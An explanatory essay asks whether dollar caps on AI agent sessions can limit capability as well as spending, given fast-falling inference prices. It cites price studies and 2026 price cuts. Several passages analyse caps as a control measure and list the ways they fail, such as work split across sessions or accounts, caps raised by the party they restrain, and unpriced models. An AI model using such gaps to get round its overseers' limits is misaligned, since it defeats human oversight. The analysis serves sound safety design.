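# Do dollar limits on AI tasks hold as inference prices fall and differ?

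## What is a dollar cap on an AI task, and what is it meant to limit?

A dollar cap stops or pauses an AI system's work on a task once that work has cost a set number of dollars. Most systems that run under such caps are agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, searching the web, running code and editing files, often unsupervised. The person who starts the agent sets the cap beforehand, perhaps 50 cents for a summary or 20 dollars for a software change. Researchers also set caps when they test models, and some runs of the coding benchmark SWE-bench allow 3 dollars per problem.

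The obvious purpose of a dollar cap is to keep the bill down. It might also seem to limit what an AI system can do, since a system with 3 dollars to spend can do only as much as 3 dollars will buy. This second purpose interests people who worry about what an unattended AI system could do, but a cap serves it only if 3 dollars keeps buying roughly what it buys today.

### What the dollars pay for

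Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Providers charge for it by the token, which is a piece of a word. OpenAI's *Language models*, an early price page, gives the rule of thumb that 1,000 tokens are about 750 words.

Providers charge one rate for input tokens, the text a model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, the text it writes. They charge a third, much lower rate for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and the model reads again. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September 2026, at 10 dollars per million input tokens, 50 dollars per million output tokens and 1 dollar per million tokens of cached input. These are list prices, before any discounts, credits or negotiated terms. Tools cost extra, with a thousand web searches adding 10 dollars.

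The cached rate, which is the price of rereading earlier text, is often the largest item in an agent's bill. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to send the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 500 and the tools supply 1,500. Over 50 steps the model writes 25,000 tokens and reads 75,000 new ones, but it rereads 2.45 million. At Astra's list prices, leaving out the surcharge for storing text in the cache, the rereading costs 2.45 dollars, the writing 1.25 dollars and the new input 75 cents, for a total of 4.45 dollars. At 100 steps the writing and new input cost twice as much, but the rereading costs about four times as much, or 9.90 dollars. The total is then 13.90 dollars, so a developer has to roughly triple the cap to let the agent take twice as many steps.

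The blogger Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, says cache reads account for 96 to 99 percent of token expenditure when agents write code. In the 50-step example, they make up 96 percent of the tokens but only 55 percent of the money, so it is probably safer to read Woolf's figure as a share of tokens. Even so, a change in the cached rate alone can substantially change what a task costs. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the cached rate from 1 dollar to 25 cents. That would have lowered the cost of the 50-step run from 4.45 dollars to about 2.61.

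### One cap, step by step

Anthropic also rents out agents that run on its own servers. Each run is a session, and a customer can set a spending limit for it under the rules in Anthropic's *Session budgets*.

The customer sets the cap, in whole US cents, when creating the session and cannot add one later. As the agent works, the platform keeps a running total, which Anthropic calls the session's list cost. It includes tokens at the public list price of whichever model used them, web searches at 10 dollars per thousand, and running time at 8 cents an hour. Negotiated discounts don't reduce this total, so when a customer who pays less than list price reaches the cap, their actual bill is still below it.

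Before each new request to the model, the platform compares the total with the cap. If the total is below the cap, the request runs to completion, whatever it costs. If the total has reached the cap, the session pauses. A paused session keeps its files and conversation and accepts the results of work already in progress, but it rejects any message that would start something new. The work resumes automatically when the customer raises or removes the cap.

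An agent can exceed its cap because spending is checked between requests. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) shows this with an agent asked to write a brief on a software market under a 10-cent cap. The agent ran a short script that launched ten web searches, and the session paused at 12 cents after about 14 seconds of running time, before the agent had written any of the brief. At the documented rate of one cent per search, the searches would account for 10 of the 12 cents. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83, about eighteen times the original cap.

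How far a task overshoots its cap depends on the size of a single request, not on the cap, so an overshoot of 2 cents is 20% of a 10-cent cap but only 0.1% of a 20-dollar one. The overshoot also grows with the number of agents working in parallel, because they share one session budget and each may have a request under way when the total passes the cap.

Anthropic refuses to create a budgeted session if any model that the agent might call has no public list price, because the platform can't count usage it can't price. If such a model turns up partway through, the session can pause, and the customer can continue only by removing the budget. This is a sensible precaution for billing, but it makes the cap less suited to restraining the most capable systems, because a developer's strongest models are often not yet on sale and so have no list price.

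The cap also applies to each run separately, not to the total across runs. If a customer schedules an agent, the platform applies the full cap to every session it starts, so a 20-dollar cap on an hourly job permits 480 dollars a day. The cap in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, is looser still. It relies on a cost estimate made by the user's own software, which Anthropic warns can differ from the bill, and it doesn't count earlier spending when a user returns to an old conversation. A separate setting limits the number of turns, and other systems combine dollar limits with limits on tokens or hours.

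Anthropic offers all this as a way to control spending. Avilla gives two examples of what can go wrong: a research task that drifts into another hundred page fetches, and a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning. Avilla writes, "Without a ceiling you find out from the invoice." The design is good for controlling spending because the meter is public, anyone can reproduce the total from the price list, and the error is about one request per agent.

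### Limiting a bill and limiting a capability

A dollar cap on a bill requires accurate metering and a reliable way to stop the task, but not stable prices. If prices halve, a 3-dollar cap still limits spending to 3 dollars, and the customer gets twice as much work for the money.

The idea that money might also limit capability comes from an older idea in AI safety, that a system with a bounded task should get bounded resources. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, each with its own task, rather than a single agent with open-ended aims. Developers can control what enters and leaves each service. They can also penalize resource use when they design it, so that optimization removes abilities the task does not need. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Limited AGI* that an artificial general intelligence, a system with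 roughly human breadth of ability, may need only limited material and cognitive powers if its activities are limited in scope. He is less hopeful than Drexler, because more power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the drive for it in many places at once. A general system also has no separate module for each subject that designers could turn down.

A dollar cap is a weak version of this idea. Drexler is mostly concerned with how developers build a system, and a system that never acquired an ability cannot use it, whatever its budget. A cap on a finished, general-purpose model leaves all of the model's abilities in place and limits only how long it can use them. A 3-dollar cap would not stop the model from doing something harmful that takes only a few cents of work.

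Drexler says that a developer can choose how much weight to put on computing costs to shape a system's behavior, and that this weight need not reflect economic costs outside the system. A developer who uses a dollar cap gives up that choice, because the market determines how much computation a dollar buys and how much a given amount of computation can accomplish.

A cap meant to limit capability must meet four conditions that a spending limit can ignore. Whoever sets the cap must know what level of performance the sum buys, and someone must reset the cap if that level changes. The meter must count all the work on the task, including work that a user has split over several sessions or charged to another account. And only someone other than the party it restrains should be able to raise the cap. In Anthropic's product a single command raises it, and Avilla suggests that a supervising program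 could be notified when a session hits its cap and decide whether to grant more. That is convenient for a spending limit, but it would make a safety limit depend on the supervising program's decisions.

### What a fixed sum buys

The demand for a stable relation between money and performance is the one that falling prices threaten most directly, and a little notation makes it exact. A capability level is a stated degree of performance on a stated kind of task, such as solving half the problems in a particular benchmark. Write c(q, t) for the cost of capability level q on date t, meaning the least money that buys that level on that date, by whichever model and method gets there most cheaply. Write q*(B, t) for the capability under a cap, the highest level that a budget of B dollars can buy on date t:

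q*(B, t) = the largest q for which c(q, t) ≤ B

Higher capability levels cost more, so c rises with q. Suppose someone wants a cap of B dollars to limit capability to a level Q. If cost rises smoothly with capability, Q must cost exactly B, because if it cost less, the leftover money would buy slightly more capability. The cap therefore holds at Q over time only if c(Q, t) equals B on every date. Once c(Q, t) falls below B, q* is higher than Q, even though the cap hasn't changed.

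The same equation gives the speed of the drift. Since c(q*(B, t), t) = B at all times, differentiating with respect to t yields

dq*/dt = −(∂c/∂t) / (∂c/∂q)

The numerator is how fast the cost of the current level of capability is falling, and the denominator is how much one more unit of capability costs. A cap loosens quickly where that extra unit is cheap and slowly where it is expensive, so the same fall in prices can matter a good deal for one kind of task and very little for another.

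Model capability comes in steps, so a fixed dollar cap loosens in jumps as prices fall. A 3-dollar cap does not loosen at all while the cost of the next level of capability falls from 40 dollars to 4. Once that cost drops below 3 dollars, the cap allows the whole next level. An operator who checks the cap before then will find that it still holds, but will not learn how close the next level is to fitting under it.

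A fall in prices has the same effect as a rise in the cap. If every level becomes k times cheaper between two dates, a budget of B dollars on the later date buys what k times B would have bought on the earlier one. After a tenfold fall, an unchanged 3-dollar cap allows as much as a 30-dollar cap did before. This comparison understates the change when new models appear, because some levels were not available at any price on the earlier date.

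Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same pair of movements for the cost of training models rather than running them. They distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, where a given investment achieves more. In the notation here, the access effect is a fall in c and the performance effect is a rise in q*. Their standard example is an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, which cost over 1,000 dollars to train in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021. They took the distinction from Tucker and colleagues (2020), who applied it to quantities of data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

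Pilz and colleagues break the relation into two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Both improve over time, and both raise performance per dollar. Inference can be divided similarly, with a price list that converts dollars into tokens and a model that turns tokens into finished work. Pilz and colleagues also warn that measured performance may improve continuously while a practical ability, such as solving coding problems, appears abruptly. This applies to inference too, so a gradual rise in q*, measured as a benchmark score, could suddenly bring a new ability within an existing cap.

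OpenAI originally charged 60 dollars per million output tokens for the standard version of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, as listed on its reference page, *GPT-4*. At that price, 3 dollars bought 50,000 output tokens, or about 37,500 words, ignoring the cost of input. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model of its new line, at 50 cents per million output tokens. Franzen (2026) reported the price that day in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* repeats it. Three dollars then bought 6 million output tokens, or about 4.5 million words, 120 times as many as with GPT-4. Input tokens cost 30 dollars per million for GPT-4 and 10 cents for Luna, so the same money bought 300 times as many.

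| Model | Date of price | Dollars per million output tokens | Output tokens for 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60.00 | 50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June 2026 | 6.00 | 500,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July 2026 | 1.20 | 2,500,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 50.00 | 60,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | 0.50 | 6,000,000 |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Luna describe the same model. OpenAI announced an 80 percent price cut in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), five weeks after introducing the model at the prices Woolf records. A 3-dollar cap on an agent using Luna allowed five times as much output on 30 July as it had the day before. Any cap calculated from list prices, as Anthropic's is, allows more output from the day the provider lowers them.

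Astra's row is unusual because a three-dollar cap allows barely more text from OpenAI's best model than it did in 2023. Three dollars bought 60,000 tokens from Astra in September 2026, compared with 50,000 from GPT-4 in 2023, though Astra is far more capable. The same cap allows a hundred times as much text from Luna. The cap can be spent on either model, so q* depends on whichever gets further with the task.

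We cannot tell from token counts which one that is. A token from one model may advance a task much further than a token from another, and a newer model may use many more tokens on a single problem. The factor of 120 therefore measures the change in how much text a dollar buys, and the change in how much capability it buys could be larger or smaller.

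## How fast has the price of a fixed level of AI performance fallen?

To measure how much capability a dollar buys, and not just how much text, researchers pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In the notation above, they hold q fixed and track c(q, t). Nearly all find a steep fall, but their estimates range from a factor of less than 2 per year to a factor of about 900. The real value of a dollar cap doubles every sixteen months at the slow end of that range and every five weeks at the fast end.

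Annual factors this far apart are easier to compare as halving times. If a price falls g times in a year at a steady pace, it halves every

12 ln 2 / ln g months.

If the price falls by a factor of 5 a year, it halves every 5.2 months. A factor of 10 gives a halving time of 3.6 months, and a factor of 13 gives 3.2 months. Because the formula uses the logarithm of g, large differences between annual factors become much smaller differences in halving time. For example, factors of 9 and 900 a year correspond to 3.8 and 1.2 months. The halving time is also more practical for anyone maintaining a dollar cap, because it is how often they would have to halve the cap to keep it as strict as it was.

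### Price per token and price per test

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the widest range of estimates in March 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They used older models' scores on six benchmarks as thresholds, such as the 33 percent that GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. For each threshold, they listed the models that matched it at a new low price per million tokens, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time.

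In Cottier and colleagues' data, GPT-4 cost 37.50 dollars per million tokens in March 2023, averaging its list prices over three input tokens for every output token. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for 50 cents. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent for 12 cents. From GPT-4 to Phi 4, the price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or 27 per year. The fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's, so it is steeper and gives the factor of 40 per year that they report.

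The slowest price trends that Cottier and colleagues report fall by a factor of about 9 a year, and the fastest by a factor of about 900. The fastest tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four models released within seven months of 2024. The price fell from 7.50 dollars to 12 cents in that time, a factor of about 60, which would become about 900 if the pace lasted a full year. Cottier and colleagues warn that the steepest falls are all recent and may not persist, and a figure extrapolated from four models deserves at least as much caution.

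Tracking the price per token has a more basic problem. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token than its predecessor and still cost more per question. Zhu (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence* that the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling because token use grew so quickly. A dollar cap applies to the whole bill, so the relevant price is the price per task.

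Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured something closer to this. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived copies of a price-comparison site. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models, many more than Cottier and colleagues had. They then estimated, for each benchmark separately:

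ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where gains are harder to see in the raw score. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs. The coefficient of interest, β₂, measures how the price of the same score changes over time. With t in years, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

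The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer looking for value would ignore the others. The cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5, 53 observations). On mock exams for AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (interval 5.3 to 25.9, 42 observations). The paper's overall estimate is a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

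The price of a given score on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the coding benchmark, fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means a rising price, so the price may have stayed flat or risen. The estimate is based on only 13 observations. Cached input also makes up much of the bill on this benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues had no record of past cached prices, so they applied current ones throughout. These limitations matter because fixing software is the closest of the three tests to the work that agents do under dollar caps.

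The other two intervals may be too narrow because the regression treats every observation as independent, even though a model enters the data again, with the same score, each time its price changes. The researchers also left out price increases, which they attribute mostly to cheap providers dropping old models. That choice is reasonable for a study of technical progress, but a user whose cheap provider drops a model still faces a higher price.

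When Gundlach and colleagues included the poor-value models again, the estimated yearly price fall shrank to a factor of 3.8 on GPQA Diamond, 7.0 on the mathematics papers and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that the developers of those models prioritized something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. The faster rates, which exclude those models, are safer for planning a cap on capability because the cap has to account for the most capability the money could buy.

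Failed attempts cost money too, so *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds to get the price of a correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in four has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents, which is more than that of a model that costs 30 cents per attempt and always succeeds. Gundlach and colleagues quote the paper's finding that the lowest cost-of-pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, but by a factor of only 3.2 a year on the harder AIME 2024.

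Erol and colleagues also examined where the savings came from. Small models did most to cut costs on basic arithmetic problems, large models on questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models on hard mathematics. Techniques applied to an existing model, such as taking a majority vote over many answers or asking the model to revise its own answer, rarely improved results enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens. This suggests that the big changes in cost come with new models, whose release dates are public, which makes a cap somewhat easier to maintain.

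### New levels get cheaper fastest

Prices have fallen much faster for high scores than for low ones, and an average over many scores hides this difference, which matters most to a dollar cap. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the price of the cheapest models in each band. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band, halving every 2.4 months, but by a factor of only 1.7 a year in the lowest, halving about every 16 months. The middle band, from 40 to 60 percent, fits no steady trend because the price dropped suddenly at one point.

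High scores get cheaper much faster than low ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because developers of stronger models may make more use of distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, or of designs that run only part of the network for each token. But high scores were also reached more recently, so the bands alone are not enough to tell whether a price falls quickly because the level is high or because it is new.

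*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), Epoch AI's largest study of the subject, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8 percent of what it was, a roughly 13-fold drop.

The pace of the price decline depended on the subject and even more on how long ago a model first reached the level. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year in games and 16 to 19 a year in mathematics. When a model has just reached a new level, the cost of that level is falling at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If the pace slows evenly between those points, the price falls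 by a factor of about 38 in the first year and 9 in the second.

Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because a company that reaches a new level of performance first can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. That would also explain much of the difference between Gundlach's bands. The most cautious kind of dollar cap, one set today to keep the newest abilities out of reach, would loosen much faster than a cap meant to hold back an ability that models have had for years, because prices for the newest levels are about to fall fastest.

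Roodman and Bye give an example in which the price fell even faster than their averages. In January 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A small model can match a large one on a well-known exam without matching it at other work, and in that case the price of the score has fallen further than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

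### How much the method matters

On two programming benchmarks, the estimated rate of price decline varies widely with the method used to fit the trend. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, in which a model writes code and improves it over five rounds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, later matched its score for 0.14 cents. Across all the score levels in the series, one method finds that the cost halves about every 2 months, which means it falls by a factor of 65 a year. Two other reasonable methods give halving times of 1.7 and 2.4 months, or factors of about 146 and 33 a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, the same three methods give halving times of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.4 months.

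These rates look too high next to the rest of the WeirdML data. The cost of many score levels fell more than a hundredfold over two years, but a hundredfold fall over that period is only tenfold a year. The rates are probably too high because the fit includes the steep first months of every level, but the flatter years that follow only for older levels. The order in which models come out also affects the rates. OpenAI released the large o1-preview and the small o1-mini on the same day. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the data would have shown a huge overnight price cut for the level both models reached.

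| Estimate | What it prices | Annual factor | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, slowest threshold | Tokens | 9 | 3.8 |
| Cottier and colleagues, GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | Tokens | 40 | 2.3 |
| Cottier and colleagues, fastest threshold | Tokens | 900 | 1.2 |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Correct answers | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | Correct answers | 24.5 | 2.6 |
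| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Benchmark runs | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mock AIME | Benchmark runs | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Benchmark runs | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| WeirdML, middle fit | Tasks | 65 | 2.0 |
| Roodman, five benchmarks | Benchmark scores | 13 | 3.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found a slower price decline than Cottier did. They priced whole benchmark runs, so the extra tokens that reasoning models use reduce the measured savings. Their data start in April 2024, which leaves out the first year after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had far more models for each benchmark, so a single cheap release has less effect on the estimated trend.

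The choice of threshold probably matters as much as any of these. Cottier's range, from 9 to 900, comes from one team using one method, and its two ends differ mainly in which score the team tracked. For general planning, a halving every three to five months seems about right, though the price of a brand-new ability can fall two or three times as fast.

### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into algorithms, hardware and competition, using open-weight models as a baseline. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model and sell access to it, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of running it. If open-weight prices fall more slowly than prices across all models, the difference should reflect shrinking profit margins on the other models. The researchers then divide the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware, using an earlier estimate that the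 cost of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year. They call what remains algorithmic progress, which covers anything else that makes a model cheaper to run at the same score, including better training data.

On GPQA Diamond, for example, the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year for all models and 4.6 for open-weight ones. The ratio of the two, about 1.2, is the part due to competition. A 30 percent fall in hardware costs is a factor of about 1.4, and dividing 4.6 by that factor leaves 3.2 for algorithms. The same calculation for the mathematics papers gives a much larger role to competition.

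| Benchmark | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | Total annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Mock AIME | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The algorithmic factor is more believable than the competition factor because it is about the same in both rows. The competition factor is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. On GPQA Diamond, the interval for open-weight models alone runs from 2.2 to 9.6, so the true competition factor could easily be 1, meaning competition had no effect. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that open-weight models improve in parallel with the best closed ones, a few months to a year behind.

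Still, the split is useful for thinking about future prices, because the three causes have different limits. Competition can cut profit margins only to zero. Hardware improves at a fairly steady pace, but chips can also become scarce. Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly in the summer and autumn of 2026. The largest cut, on 30 July, lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. In one day, Luna's users got a price drop that would take about seven and a half months at Roodman's average rate of decline.

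OpenAI presented the cut as passing on efficiency gains to customers. A notice on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to reduce its own running costs. The model made the low-level code for the chips more efficient, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. It also made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient by improving speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's fuller account, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, looked for calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel.

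Even if the two gains are fully separate, together they lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent, which is too little to explain an 80 percent price cut. OpenAI also cut prices unevenly. Luna's price fell by 80 percent, the mid-sized Terra's fell by 20 percent and Sol's stayed the same, although the forum notice credits the gains to GPT-5.6 as a whole. Luna may have had savings of its own that OpenAI did not describe, but the simpler explanation is that it faced the toughest competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have lost to one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

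A figure from OpenAI provides a rough check on the academic estimates. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports the company's claim that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier, and that a task which cost a dollar on those models costs about 6 cents on Luna. That means the price fell by a factor of nearly 17 in a year. OpenAI chose the comparison, so it is likely to be flattering, but it is not far from Roodman's estimate of 13.

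Anthropic and OpenAI kept going through September. Woolf's timeline shows how closely the moves followed one another:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Input and output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Anthropic makes the launch price of Claude Sonnet 5 permanent | 2 and 10 dollars |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 4 and 20 dollars, from 5 and 30 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | 2 and 10 dollars |
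| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 and 20 dollars, from 5 and 25 for Opus 5 |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 and 10 dollars |

Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. Woolf agrees that efficiency played a part but thinks the two companies are also competing on price. Woolf notes that developers can now switch models by changing a single setting, so neither company can keep its prices high for long.

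The last row is the most striking for a dollar cap. Woolf judges GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September at 10 dollars for input and 50 for output. If that is right, the token price of roughly the best performance OpenAI sold fell by a factor of five in 26 days. A cap based on Astra's prices at the start of the month would have allowed five times as much work of the same quality by the end of it, provided the two models use similar numbers of tokens.

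The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes Epoch AI's figures to mean that open models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, since those companies are also making each level of performance cheaper. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models were the best value at low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond, while closed models led mainly at the top. The price cut to Luna was an attempt to regain the low-priced part of the market. Whether open or closed models are cheaper makes little difference to someone with a dollar cap, because c(q, t) follows whichever model is cheapest.

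### Could the fall slow down or reverse?

Average prices paid across the market fell along with list prices. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two indexes of what customers pay. The index from the research firm Silicon Data stood at 2.07 dollars per million tokens in late May 2026 and had fallen 54 percent by late October. The index from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, had fallen 48 percent from its February peak. Both averages drop when customers move to cheaper models or reread more cached text, so they are weak evidence of how much the price of a fixed level of performance fell.

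Rents for GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, rose in 2026 while token prices fell, as Phillips shows in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, published at the end of November. Phillips concludes that AI companies charge less than their services cost and that the gap is growing. The costs may well keep rising, because borrowing is getting more expensive and regulators are pushing back against new data centers.

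The two lines on the chart don't establish this, though it would be worrying for buyers if true. A GPU that costs more per hour can still produce cheaper tokens if it produces enough more of them in that hour, and better software increases its output. The mix of tokens has also shifted toward kinds that cost less to produce. Jason Li's 18 November estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, is that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Li's measure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and it suggests that newer hardware is better at inference than the usual figures imply.

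Even so, sellers may be subsidizing 2026 prices. Price studies record what buyers pay, so they don't show whether a price fell because the technology got cheaper or because sellers were losing money. Nils Lehr made this point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and guessed that the curve would be much flatter with the losses added back in. The effect is easy to overestimate, though. If companies charged half of what their services cost and then raised prices to break even, prices would double, but if they kept falling 13-fold a year, they would return to their earlier level in a little over three months. For breaking even to reverse a full year's decline, companies would have to be charging a thirteenth of their costs.

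A lasting slowdown is more plausible than a reversal, and Gundlach's split can be used to estimate how large it could be. If margins stop shrinking, the price of a given score would keep falling at the open-weight rate, by a factor of about 4.6 a year, halving every five and a half months. If hardware also stops getting cheaper, algorithms alone would cut the price by a factor of about 3.2 a year, halving it every seven months. If hardware rents doubled in a year and sellers passed on the full increase, the price would still fall by a factor of 1.6. Rents would have to more than triple every year to keep the price steady.

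Progress in algorithms may also slow. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers are near the limits of what reinforcement learning can add to a model, and that further progress will come from letting models think for longer, which costs money on every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* counters that such costs can be high when an ability is new but need not stay high, given how quickly the price of reaching a given level has fallen so far. Both could be right, since Ord is mostly concerned with the cost of abilities that models don't yet have, while a dollar cap allows more over time because the abilities they already have keep getting cheaper.

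A company can raise a list price or let a discount lapse. OpenAI limited its August price cut to three months, but by the end of that period it was selling a newer Sol for half the discounted price. No one can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Its owner may stop supporting it and cheap providers may drop it, but anyone with a copy can still run it for the price of the hardware and electricity. This puts a ceiling on the future price of a given level of performance, and the ceiling falls whenever someone publishes a better model.

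## What does the same number of dollars buy from one year to the next?

The price studies hold performance fixed and measure how its cost changes. A dollar cap limits spending, so a more direct test is to choose a budget B and track q*(B, t), the highest level of capability that the budget buys at date t. Researchers do this less often, partly because most benchmark results don't include costs. In those that do, a fixed sum buys a good deal more from year to year, though how much more depends on the task.

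### Exam scores on a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues also set several ceilings on the cost of a full run of each benchmark and tracked the best score any model reached under each ceiling. On the mock AIME papers, a 10-cent run scored about as well as a 1-dollar run had three months earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, scores kept rising at about the same pace under low ceilings as under high ones. On GPQA Diamond, the best score without a ceiling kept rising, while scores under a ceiling flattened out.

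The AIME comparison covers three months in which costs fell unusually fast. A tenfold saving every three months would compound to 10,000-fold a year, but the same data give a factor of only 11.7 over the whole period. Still, an operator who set a 1-dollar cap at the start of those three months would have needed to cut it to 10 cents by the end to keep it equally strict.

To separate better models from bigger bills, Gundlach and colleagues fitted two regressions. One relates the logit of a model's score to time alone. The other adds the cost of the run:

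logit(score) = α + β_t · t + β_p · log₁₀(cost) + error

When the equation includes cost, β_t measures how fast scores rise if spending stays the same. The table gives both versions of β_t for the best-value models and what each would mean for a score that starts the year at 50 percent.

| Benchmark | Logits gained per year | Logits gained per year at constant cost | Score a year later | Score a year later at constant cost |
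|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 93% | 90% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth on the other two benchmarks. So a spending cap would have allowed most of a year's progress on exam-style mathematics, but only about half on science questions.

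The coefficient β_p helps explain the difference. On GPQA Diamond, spending ten times as much adds 0.57 logits, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to 64 percent. On AIME it adds 1.5 logits, enough to raise 50 percent to 82 percent. Prices for AIME also fell fast, and a higher score took little extra money, so the score available under a fixed dollar cap rose quickly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, did more for mathematics and coding than for science questions, and it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. A simpler reason may also be that GPQA Diamond tests a lot of specialist knowledge, which large models hold more of, and large models cost more per token.

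The flat stretch on GPQA Diamond seems to have ended. In Roodman and Bye's example, a 75 percent score on all 198 questions cost about 59 dollars with o3 and, by the middle of 2026, about 8 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Eight cents happens to be the median cost among the best-value models in Gundlach's data, which end in November 2025. An operator who concluded from the flat curve that a small cap was holding would have been wrong within a year.

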